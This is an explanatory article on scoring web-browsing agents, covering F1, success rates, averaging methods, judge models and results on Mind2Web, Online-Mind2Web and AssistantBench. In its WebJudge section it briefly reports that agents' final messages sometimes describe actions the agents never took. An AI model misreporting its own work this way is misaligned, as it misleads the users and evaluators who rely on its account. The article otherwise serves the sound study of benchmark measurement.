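# How web-browsing agents are scored on information-seeking tasks: F1, success rates, and results by difficulty and domain

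## How answers from a web-browsing agent are scored

A web-browsing agent is an AI model that searches, opens and reads web pages over many steps to complete a task. An information-seeking task is one whose result is an answer found on the web (a fact, a list or a table) rather than an action such as a purchase. Research papers often call agents built for such tasks "deep research agents". Researchers compare agents using a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

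The two most common scores are the success rate and F1. The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent gets entirely right, while F1, a measure from research on document search, gives partial credit. The two scores can differ a lot. On the 900 questions in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had an F1 of 81.90 out of 100 and a success rate of 66.09%.

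### One task, from question to answer

One DeepSearchQA question asks for every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The agent receives the question as text and works through it in steps. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of document search for such agents, defines each step as reasoning, calling a tool or giving the final answer. Here the agent might search for the World Bank's population table, open it, note the countries in the right range, then look up life expectancy and immunisation in turn, removing the countries that fall short. No web page confirms that the resulting list is complete, so the agent also has to judge when to stop.

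The scorer then compares the list with the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Producing a reference answer takes research, which can contain mistakes. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) record and grade the sources behind every reference value in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, a benchmark whose tasks ask for tables of industry figures. The grades run from official filings down to informal or unverified pages, and outsiders can use the record to check a disputed figure. Gupta and colleagues score only the final answer, and they acknowledge that a lucky guess therefore scores as well as sound research.

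The harness is everything around the model in a test: the search tool, the page reader, the prompts, the limits on steps and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the handling of memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results. By this account, evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

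Limits on tool use vary widely between experiments. Xie and colleagues gave all nine model configurations the same three tools (web search, page visits and PDF downloads) and capped each task at 200 tool calls and 30 minutes. The agent in *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) could make up to 600 tool calls. An agent that needs 300 calls to work through a long list would finish under the 600-call limit but not the 200-call limit, and a reader who saw only the two scores might attribute the difference to the model. *DAGent* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every method the same underlying model, tools and document search, so the methods differ in how they plan their work and manage their memory.

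Benchmark makers also report scores on splits, which are parts of a benchmark, such as its hard questions or one subject area. In machine learning, "split" also refers to the division between training and test data. For example, the experiments in *DAGent* use 680 questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark for training and 150 for evaluation.

Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, testers often run each task several times. Suppose an agent scores an F1 of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in three runs of one task. Avg@3, the mean score, is 0.70. Max@3, the best score, is 1.00, and Pass@3 counts the task as solved because one run solved it. As Anthropic points out, the Pass figure rises with every extra attempt, so comparing one agent's Pass@3 with another agent's single-run result favours the first.

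### Precision, recall and F1

Let S be the set of items that the agent submitted and G the set of items in the reference answer. The items may be words, table cells, table rows or list entries. S∩G is the set of items that appear in both, and vertical bars count the items in a set. Then:

precision = |S∩G| / |S|

recall = |S∩G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|S∩G| / (|S| + |G|)

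Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, recall is the share of reference items that the agent submitted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a reference answer has 8 items and the agent submits 10, of which 6 are correct. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, recall is 6/8, or 0.75, and F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. The task counts as a failure in the success rate because the answer includes wrong items and omits correct ones. It would still count as a failure if the agent had found all 8 items but included one wrong item, although F1 would then be 16/17, or 0.94.

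The set version of the formula is more convenient because it gives 0 for an empty answer, where precision alone would be 0/0. It also makes the penalty easy to see, since 1 − F1 is the number of false items plus the number of missed items, divided by |S| + |G|. In the example, that is (4 + 2)/18. False and missed items count equally in the numerator, so an agent has some room to hedge by adding guesses to its list.

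Exact match is stricter than F1. It scores an answer 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. A list scores 1 only if S and G are the same set, which Gupta and colleagues call "fully correct". The success rate is the average of these scores. When a question has a single answer and the agent gives only one, F1 and exact match are equal. They can differ on lists and tables, where one error reduces exact match to 0 even if F1 remains high, and longer answers have more room for such errors.

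### Who decides that two items match

All of these formulas require deciding whether a submitted item is in the reference answer. A program that looks for exact text matches would reject "UK" where the reference has "United Kingdom". Many benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an agent's answer matches the reference answer. Gupta and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare every submitted item with the reference list. According to Anthropic, grading by model costs more than running a program, can give different verdicts from one run to the next, and needs calibration against human graders.

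Published checks suggest that judge models are decent but far from exact. Xie and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with human graders on 200 table cells and found agreement of κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Beyond Domains* (2026), a study of agents that reuse skills across websites, cites about 85% agreement with humans for a GPT-4.1 judge on the benchmark Mind2Web. When the same judge grades two agents, its errors may cancel out in the comparison, but they may not, especially if one agent phrases its answers in a way the judge tends to misread.

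Judge errors also affect success rates on long lists much more than they affect F1. Suppose an agent submits a perfect list of 20 items and the judge wrongly rejects one. F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.95, while success falls from 1 to 0. Success on a long list is harder for the agent to achieve even when the judge makes no errors.

### Averaging over tasks

There is more than one way to combine results from hundreds of tasks into a single benchmark score. Suppose task A has 2 reference items and the agent finds both, while task B has 98 and the agent finds 49. Neither answer has a false item, so precision is 1 on both tasks, and F1 is 1.00 on task A and 0.67 on task B.

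The macro average is the mean of the two F1 scores, 0.83. It gives every task the same weight, so a task with 3 items counts as much as one with 3,000. Pooling treats all the items as if they belonged to one large task. Counted this way, the agent submitted 51 items, all correct, out of 100 in the reference, and F1 is 102/151, or 0.68. Another method averages precision and recall over the tasks first (1.00 and 0.75) and computes F1 from those means, which gives 0.86.

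These three measures summarize the same answers but can rank agents differently. For example, a second agent might find 1 of the 2 items in task A and 70 of the 98 in task B, again with no false items.

| | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task A (2 items) | 2 found, F1 1.00 | 1 found, F1 0.67 |
| Task B (98 items) | 49 found, F1 0.67 | 70 found, F1 0.83 |
| Macro average F1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
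| F1 on pooled items | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| F1 from mean precision and mean recall | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Success rate | 50% | 0% |

The first agent does better on task A and the second on task B. The first agent scores higher on three of the four summary measures but clearly lower on pooled F1. Someone who wants as many correct items as possible would pick the second agent, while someone who asks many small questions and a few large ones would probably pick the first.

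Researchers use "macro F1" both for the mean of F1 scores and for F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists the same two formulas. F1 computed from the means is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores, and the gap can approach 0.5. Opitz and Burst showed this for averages over classes, but the same algebra applies to averages over tasks.

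The mean of per-task F1 scores differs from the F1 of mean precision and mean recall when the balance between precision and recall varies from task to task. In an extreme case, one task has a single reference item, which the agent submits in a list of 100, and another has 100 reference items, of which the agent submits one. Both answers are nearly worthless, with an F1 of 0.02 each, so their mean F1 is 0.02. Yet mean precision and mean recall are both just over 0.50, and so is the F1 computed from them. Opitz and Burst also constructed a pair of classifiers that the two formulas rank in opposite order. They recommend the mean of F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. Gupta and colleagues state that they compute precision, recall and F1 for each question and then average over the questions.

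A mean also hides how scores are spread. An agent can get a macro F1 of 0.5 by scoring 0.5 on every question, or by answering half the questions perfectly and failing the rest. In the chapter *Evaluation* of the 1970s textbook *Information Retrieval*, C. J. van Rijsbergen wrote that scores in document search are far from bell-shaped, so anyone who quotes an average should show the distribution next to it. Reporting a success rate beside an F1 score shows a little of that distribution.

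### Where F1 came from

That chapter, which reworks a 1974 paper, is also the origin of F1. Van Rijsbergen wanted one number for how well a search system had done when it returned a set of documents. Van Rijsbergen's measure, E, captures the mismatch between the retrieved set and the relevant set. It is the number of documents in only one of the two sets, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. F1 is 1 − E.

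The chapter also gives a reason to prefer this shape to a plain average. A user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but be less willing to make the same trade again. The general form of E has a parameter β for users who care β times as much about recall as about precision. The "1" in F1 means that β is 1, so ranking agents by F1 assumes that users care about precision and recall equally.

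The measure reached language processing through a 1992 evaluation of programs that read messages about terrorist incidents and filled in templates with details such as the perpetrators and targets. In *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor adopted "van Rijsbergen's F-measure", explaining that a system with 50% precision and 50% recall should beat one with 80% precision and 20% recall. A plain average gives both systems 50, whereas F1 gives them 50 and 32. Chinchor computed the official figure from totals over all the templates, so it was F1 on pooled items.

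In 2003, the US standards agency NIST ran a question-answering contest that separately scored questions with one short answer, list questions and definition questions (Voorhees, 2003, *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*). The 2004 contest kept the same scoring (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*). List questions asked for things such as the books that Franz Kafka wrote. Precision was the number of correct and distinct answers divided by the number of answers returned, so repeated answers lowered it. The list score was the mean F1 over 55 questions, which had 8.8 known answers on average and as many as 41. This is a macro average over lists, essentially the same as in DeepSearchQA, except that human assessors judged the answers.

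Lists were hard for the systems of the time. The best system answered 77.0% of the short-answer questions correctly and reached an F1 of 0.622 on the list questions, while the tenth-best group's F1 was 0.125. The human judging was somewhat inconsistent. Fifteen pairs of submissions contained identical lists, but in eight of those pairs the average scores differed by up to 0.006.

F1 on the words of an answer became a standard score later, with *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Its scoring program ignores punctuation, articles and word order, and computes F1 from the overlap between the words in the answer and the reference. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the mean over all questions. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words,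 as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 0 on exact match and 2 × 2/(2 + 4), or 0.67, on F1.

That leniency suits phrases copied out of a paragraph better than it suits facts. If the reference is "19 October 1512", an agent that answers "19 October 1521" matches two words out of three and also gets 0.67, even though its date is wrong by nine years. F1 on words and F1 on list entries therefore measure different things with the same formula, and a reader has to know which one a benchmark uses before comparing scores.

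### Domains and difficulty

Many benchmarks break their scores down by domain, meaning subject area, but the label "cross-domain" has two unrelated meanings. *Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of tasks on real websites, uses it for a test on domains left out of the training data. The test consists of 912 tasks from two such domains, Information and Service. An agent trained on the other domains has seen no websites or tasks from these two, so its score measures how well it generalises to new domains.

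Elsewhere, "cross-domain" only means that a benchmark covers many subjects. One example is DRACO, which the reference list of *LifeSearch* (2026) gives the full title "a cross-domain benchmark for deep research accuracy, completeness, and objectivity". Xie and colleagues describe DRACO as spanning 10 domains, and DeepSearchQA covers 17 fields. Scores on such benchmarks measure breadth, but they don't show how an agent performs on unfamiliar subjects, because nobody has kept the benchmarks' subjects out of the tested models' training data.

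Benchmarks grade difficulty in different ways. Some count steps, such as the links an agent must follow from a starting page or the inferences needed to get from the evidence to the answer. Others count sources, and distinguish questions that can be answered from one web page from those that need facts from two or more. Xie and colleagues report both counts for their reference answers, with an average of 3.2 web addresses per table cell and 2.8 steps per cell whose value the agent has to derive. The two counts can disagree, because a single fact may be on a page five links from the start, while two facts on separate pages may each take only one search to find.

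Even when a task requires more sources, finding them may not be the hard part. In tests by Xie and colleagues, failures to retrieve information caused only 12–14% of the errors, while more than 70% came from failures to derive the right figure or to handle conflicting and missing evidence.

The remaining method is to test a model on each question and call the question hard if the model usually fails. Anthropic recommends something similar for tests of new abilities, which it says should target tasks the agent struggles with and start with a low pass rate. Difficulty measured this way depends on the model used, and a stronger model may answer the "hard" questions easily. The method also tends to collect faulty questions, because a benchmark maker who keeps only the questions that models get wrong will keep the broken ones too. Anthropic notes that if a strong model fails a task in every one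 of many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task itself is broken.

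## Mind2Web: unseen websites, unseen domains and F1 on single actions

*Mind2Web*, released by a team at Ohio State University in 2023, provides the test on held-out domains. Most datasets for web agents at the time used simulated websites or covered only a few real ones. Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites in five broad domains: Travel, Shopping, Entertainment, Service and Information. Each task states a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, and leaves the steps to the agent. Many of the goals are actions, like booking a flight, so only part of the benchmark tests information seeking. Even on those tasks, the benchmark scores what the agent clicks and types rather than checking an answer.

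### Recorded tasks and three splits

Crowd workers proposed the tasks and carried them out in a browser that recorded each action and saved a copy of each page. Tests run on these saved copies. At every step the agent receives the goal, the current page and a list of the correct actions so far, and it predicts the next action. An action consists of an element on the page, such as a link, button or text box, and an operation on it (clicking, typing a given text or selecting a given option). The average task takes 7.3 actions, and the average page has 1,135 elements.

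The tester supplies the correct history at every step, so an agent that goes wrong at step 2 still starts step 3 from the right place. On a live website, it would have to continue from wherever its mistake left it.

Mind2Web uses 1,009 tasks for training and divides the rest into three splits by how much a model could have learned about them from the training tasks.

| Split | Test tasks | What the training tasks cover |
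| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-task | 252, from 69 websites | Other tasks on the same websites |
| Cross-website | 177 | Other websites in the same domains |
| Cross-domain | 912, from 73 websites | Nothing from the Information and Service domains |

(The task counts add up to 2,350, but the website counts don't work. The paper gives 73 websites for training and another 73 for the cross-domain split, which can't overlap, out of a total of 137.)

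### Four scores for one action

Element accuracy is 1 if the agent picks the right element and 0 otherwise. Clicking a button and clicking the text inside it usually have the same effect, so elements that the scoring rules treat as equivalent to the right one also count as correct.

Operation F1 compares the words of the predicted operation with those of the recorded one, as SQuAD's F1 does for answers. A click has no text, so its score is either 1 or 0.

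A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are correct, and a task succeeds only if all its steps do. The first three scores are macro averages over tasks. For example:

step success rate = mean over tasks of (correct steps in the task / all steps in the task)

Suppose the goal is to find a flight from New York, and the recorded action is to type "New York" into the departure box. The agent picks the right box but types "New York City". Element accuracy is 1. The predicted operation has four words (TYPE, New, York, City) and the recorded one has only the first three, so operation F1 is 2 × 3/(4 + 3), or 0.86. *Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as comparing only the typed text, which would give 2 × 2/(3 + 2), or 0.80. Either way, the step fails because the operation doesn't match exactly.

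If the task has three other steps and the agent gets them all right, it scores 1.00 on element accuracy, 0.96 on operation F1, 0.75 on step success and 0 on task success. On the real website, searching for "New York City" would probably have worked just as well.

### Unseen domains were no harder than unseen websites

Mind2Web tests its own agent, MindAct, which works in two stages. A small language model ranks the elements on the page and keeps the top 50. A larger model then chooses among them in groups of up to five until one remains or it has rejected them all. The first stage leaves the right element out of the top 50 in 11–15% of steps, depending on the split, and the second stage cannot correct this.

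The table gives MindAct's results, in per cent, with two models in the second stage. The team trained Flan-T5 XL on the 1,009 training tasks, while GPT-3.5 had only three examples in its prompt.

| Model | Split | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 XL | Cross-task | 55.1 | 75.7 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Cross-website | 42.0 | 65.2 | 38.9 | 5.1 |
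| Flan-T5 XL | Cross-domain | 42.1 | 66.5 | 39.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Cross-task | 20.3 | 56.6 | 17.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Cross-website | 19.3 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Cross-domain | 21.6 | 52.8 | 18.6 | 1.0 |

Flan-T5 XL's step success fell 13 points on unseen websites, and fell no further when the domains were unseen too. Over five repeats with the candidate elements shuffled differently, the averages for these two settings were 39.5% and 39.6%, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

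Too few tasks succeeded to tell whether task success is an exception. The rate was 5.1% on unseen websites and 2.9% on unseen domains, but 5.1% of 177 tasks is only nine tasks. A smaller version of Flan-T5 had the opposite result, with 1.1% on unseen websites and 2.7% on unseen domains.

According to *Mind2Web*, the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how websites are designed and how they respond to users. Tasks in different domains share many operations, such as filling in a date or applying a filter, and a language model may already be able to break a task into rough steps. Judging only by these results, that explanation seems plausible to me.

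 The experiment cannot separate the two causes completely, though, since every unseen domain also consists of unseen websites.

Task success was low everywhere because a single wrong step fails the whole task. If errors were independent, an agent that gets 52% of steps right would complete a task of average length (7.3 steps) 0.8% of the time. Flan-T5 XL completed 5.2% of tasks, presumably because some are short or consist only of easy steps.

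### Models that never trained on Mind2Web

The split names describe how the test tasks relate to Mind2Web's training set. For a model that wasn't trained on that set, "cross-task" tasks are no more familiar than "cross-domain" ones.

In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained open models on recordings of people using web applications, covering more than 250 web domains, and then tested the models on Mind2Web without further training. With a first stage that filtered the page elements, the larger model's step success was 51.2% on the cross-task split, 51.3% on cross-website and 51.2% on cross-domain. The recordings included shopping sites, social networks and business software, so the Information and Service domains may not have been new to this model. The same is true of any general-purpose model trained on a large part of the web.

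These flat scores suggest that most of Flan-T5 XL's 13-point drop on unseen websites came from losing the advantage of familiar websites. The three splits contain different tasks, so harder tasks could also have lowered its score, but neither ScribeAgent nor GPT-3.5 dropped by nearly as much on the same splits.

ScribeAgent's results also show how matching a recording can penalise reasonable behaviour. Its task success was 0% on two splits and 2.3% on the third, though it got half of the steps right. The model tended to click a text box before typing in it, whereas the correct action in Mind2Web is to type immediately. It also chose elements nested inside the recorded one, or a different link with the same function. When Shen and colleagues relaxed the matching rules, element accuracy and task success rose by an average of 8%.

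Because of a copying error, their comparison table lists GPT-3.5's cross-domain figures as those of MindAct with GPT-4. It gives GPT-4's step success as 18.6%, but the original figure was 26.4%, from a sample of 50 tasks.

### An agent that always clicks

Wang and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Mind2Web with screenshots and the same three splits. One model chooses the operation and describes the element, and another finds the element on the screenshot. To check the scoring, they kept the agent's choice of elements but replaced every operation with CLICK. The table compares the results with those for the operations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose.

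| Score (%) | Operations | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation F1 | Chosen by Claude | 79.2 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Operation F1 | Always CLICK | 83.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| Step success | Chosen by Claude | 41.0 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| Step success | Always CLICK | 35.7 | 30.7 | 35.1 |

Always clicking raised operation F1 by more than 4 points on every split but lowered step success by more than 5 points. Its operation F1 scores were also higher than any in the original 2023 results, where the highest were 76.8, 67.6 and 67.3.

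A rule that always predicts CLICK scores 81–84% because that is the share of clicks in the average task. It gets an F1 of 1 on every step where the recorded action is a click, and 0 on a step such as typing "New York", where its prediction shares no words with the reference. A model that tries to predict the operation can score lower, because it loses points whenever it types where the recording has a click, or types slightly different text.

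People often choose F1 for unbalanced classes because it can expose a rule that ignores the rare ones, but it must be calculated for each class to do so. If 83% of steps are clicks, a rule that always predicts CLICK has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1 on the click class, for an F1 of 0.91. Its F1 on typing and on selecting is 0, so the mean over the three classes, one of the macro F1 scores that Opitz and Burst studied, is only 0.30. Mind2Web instead averages over steps and then over tasks, so the most common operation has the most influence on the score.

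Wang and colleagues prefer step success, which requires the agent to choose the right element but has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An agent that found every element but could only click would have a step success rate of about 83%, while failing every task that involves typing or selecting.

### From saved pages to live websites

Mind2Web acknowledges another problem with saved pages. If an agent takes a valid route that the crowd worker didn't take, it fails the task because the next page wasn't saved. Live websites solve this problem, but they change, which creates a different one.

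In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference actions. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Of these, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from the related benchmark Mind2Web-Live, and 75 are new. The researchers left out ambiguous tasks and websites that block automated visitors, and they promised to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. Scores from 2025 and 2026 may therefore be based on slightly different sets of tasks.

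The score is a success rate. Difficulty depends on how many steps a human annotator needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium tasks took 6 to 10, and the 74 hard tasks took 11 or more.

Xue and colleagues wanted harder tasks because developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark with live tasks on 15 websites. A language model had generated many of those tasks from Mind2Web examples. To see how much navigation the tasks required, the researchers wrote a simple search agent that sends one query to Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It never uses the website's own menus, filters or forms.

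This agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks: nearly 50% of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. For this search agent, an average WebVoyager task was about as hard as an easy Online-Mind2Web task. A high score on WebVoyager could come largely from looking things up on Google.

### Results by level

Xue and colleagues then tested six agents, starting each one on the right website and telling it not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run, and a third resolved disagreements. The table combines their results with Steel.dev's published breakdown by difficulty level. Operator's figures for medium and hard tasks are estimates, calculated from the average drops between levels that Xue and colleagues report.

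| Agent | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Operator | 83.1 | about 58 | about 43 | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 28.0 |

Every agent did worse as the tasks got longer. Claude Computer Use 3.7 beat Operator on easy tasks but lost to it on the others. The bottom four agents are too close to rank, because with 300 tasks and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 2.6 points, almost as large as the whole range between them. SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, still did as well as three later agents.

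Wrong or missing filters and sorting options accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation mistakes for 19.6%. Operator also explored a lot, taking 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotators on tasks it completed.

### WebJudge and its errors

Human judging is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built a judge model called WebJudge. It first lists the task's requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating for a restaurant. Next it scores the relevance of each screenshot in the run from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Finally it uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't use the agent's final message, because these messages sometimes describe things the agent hasn't done.

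WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini and on 83.6% when it used GPT-4o. WebVoyager's judge agreed on 78.7% and 73.9% with the same models, respectively.

Agreement rates have the same problem with unbalanced classes as operation F1. If an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with humans 70% of the time. On SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, that rule would get 70.4% agreement. An earlier judge, AgentTrek, averaged only 66.9% on those agents, but WebJudge does clearly better than the rule.

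WebJudge's remaining errors don't cancel out. It gave all six agents higher success rates than the human judges did when it used GPT-4o, and lower ones when it used o4-mini. Operator scored 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini, compared with 61.3% from the human judges. OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, now asks everyone to use o4-mini.

The gap has been larger for some later agents. Steel.dev lists results that Yutori, which makes the Navigator agent, reported under both kinds of judging.

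| Agent | Human judges (%) | WebJudge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 |

Claude 4.5 ranks last under human judging and second under WebJudge. A comparison between one agent's human-judged score and another's WebJudge score could be off by more than 10 points.

### The same models in two scaffolds

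Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran the benchmark with several models in two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. A scaffold is the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model act as an agent. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use is a framework for controlling a browser. The success rates below come from the leaderboard's pages for *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use*. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to the amount of reasoning the model does.

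| Model | SeeAct (%) | Browser-Use (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, medium | 42.33 | 32.00 |
| o3, medium | 39.00 | 29.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.67 | 39.33 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.00 | 20.00 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.67 | 18.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.33 | 36.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.33 | 39.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.33 | 38.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.67 | 29.00 |
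| DeepSeek V3 | not listed | 32.33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | not listed | 25.33 |

GPT-5 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points with the SeeAct scaffold but loses by 6 with the Browser-Use scaffold, so which model scores higher depends on the scaffold tested.

Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 6 points higher with Browser-Use. The OpenAI models that scored lower with Browser-Use were GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, which all reason before they answer. The table includes no explanation for this difference.

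Each figure comes from a single run, because repeated runs would have cost too much. With 300 tasks, differences of 10 points or more are unlikely to be chance, but the 3-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4 could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got 56.3% in the human-judged test by Xue and colleagues, where it ran in Anthropic's own Computer Use agent. The same model therefore has scores of 28%, 38% and 56% on the same benchmark, though the scaffold may not account for the whole gap because the judging also differed.

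The leaderboard's cost figures need more caution. Kapoor and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, nine times as much as GPT-5 with SeeAct, but scored slightly lower. In October 2026 the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page carried a notice that some costs were exactly double the correct amount and others were correct, without identifying which. The maintainers have stopped adding new models, so the table ends with models from August 2025.

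### Scores in 2026

The best agents now complete nearly all the tasks, although the scores come from several kinds of judge.

| Agent | Success rate (%) | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blink | 100 | Human reviewers at Careerflow |
| Hark Handoff | 97.67 | Human judges |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3 | Human judges |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97 | The developer's own judge model |
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | OpenAI has not published the judge |

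The scores for Handoff and Navigator appear in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* and differ by one task. Careerflow, the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation, charges developers $3,500 to review all 300 runs and donates part of the fee to OSU NLP Group. To appear on the leaderboard, an agent needs both this review and a WebJudge score.

*Online Mind2Web* (Jain, 2026), published on the developer's blog in February, announced Blink's perfect score. Careerflow confirms that it reviewed the runs, but its leaderboard table does not include Blink.

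Browser Use's score comes from *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, by Müller, the company's chief executive. He argues that judges based on screenshots no longer suit agents that write code to extract data, because information that never appeared on the screen looks made up. The objection is reasonable, but the company is still grading its own agent with a judge it designed. Müller reports that the automated process that improved the agent saw only training data, and that the benchmark score rose as a side effect. The company published its prompts, results and verdicts, so others can check them, whereas OpenAI published neither the judge nor the task results behind GPT-5.4's score.

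Secondhand lists give different scores for the same agents. Müller lists an agent called TinyFish at 81% and one that combines Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool called Agent Browser Protocol at 86%, while Steel.dev lists them at 90.0% and 90.53%.

The difficulty levels also no longer separate the best agents. Handoff completed all the easy and hard tasks and failed only some medium ones. Navigator n1.5 scored 100% on easy tasks, 96.5% on medium and 96.1% on hard. The number of steps a person needs was a good guide to difficulty for the agents of early 2025, but it is of little use in predicting which tasks these agents fail. Müller attributes Browser Use's few remaining failures to unavailable websites, ambiguous instructions and pages that have changed since the benchmark was created.

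## AssistantBench: partial credit and unanswered questions

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent's answer, which the agent may look for anywhere on the web, whereas Mind2Web and its successor score what an agent does on a given website. AssistantBench has 214 questions that take a person at least several minutes of browsing to answer. One question is which gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York have classes before 7 a.m. An agent has to find the nearby gyms on a map and then look for each gym's timetable on its website.

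A program scores the answers by fixed rules, without a judge model. It gives partial credit for near misses and scores a blank answer the same as a completely wrong one. Both rules had a large effect on the results.

### Three sets of tasks

The researchers and their acquaintances supplied the first tasks from searches they had recently needed to do. The team kept 72 of the 128 suggestions. It dropped questions with many possible answers and questions whose answers change quickly, such as where to find the cheapest musical ticket for tonight, and it often added a date or place to make an answer more stable. Two crowd workers then used these tasks as templates for new ones, for example by changing the actor in a question about films. Another 35 professionals in fields such as biology and geography contributed searches from their work.

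| Set | Tasks | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 70 | 18 people, including members of the team |
| Crowd-written | 102 | Two crowd workers adapting general tasks |
| Expert | 42 | 35 professionals, plus two tasks moved from the general set |

The answers come from 525 pages on 258 websites. Only 20% of tasks in the first two sets have their answer at a single web address, compared with 70% in the expert set.

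The team published the answers to 33 tasks for development, none of them from the expert set. The other 181 tasks form the test set, whose answers are not public.

### How each type of answer earns credit

AssistantBench scores string answers, such as names or titles, by F1 on words. In one task, the agent must find the highest-rated Daniel Craig film that runs under 150 minutes and is available on Netflix in the US. The reference answer is "Glass Onion: A Knives Out Mystery". An agent that answers "Knives Out" has named a different film, but both words appear in the reference. If the scorer ignores the article "A", as SQuAD's does, F1 is 2 × 2/(2 + 5), or 0.57. One of the tested models answered "Casino Royale", which is equally wrong but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

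For a list, the scorer first pairs each submitted item with the reference item it most resembles, using code from DROP, an older reading benchmark. It then averages the F1 scores of the pairs, counting any item without a partner as 0. The reference answer to the gym question is "CrossFit East River" and "Avea Pilates East Village". An agent that submits "Avea Pilates" and "CrossFit East River" gets 2 × 2/(2 + 4), or 0.67, for the Pilates gym and 1 for the CrossFit gym, so it scores 0.83 for the task.

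For numbers, the score depends on the ratio between the agent's answer A′ and the reference answer A:

score = max{0, 1 − log(max(A, A′) / min(A, A′))}

The published formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Yoran and colleagues write that the score reaches zero when the answer is off by an order of magnitude, which implies base 10. A guess of 500 against a reference of 1,000 would then score 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. With a natural logarithm, the default in many programming languages, the same guess would score 0.31, and any answer off by a factor of 2.7 or more would score 0. Inspect Evals' *AssistantBench*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, also omits the base, so two versions of the scorer could give the same inexact number different scores.

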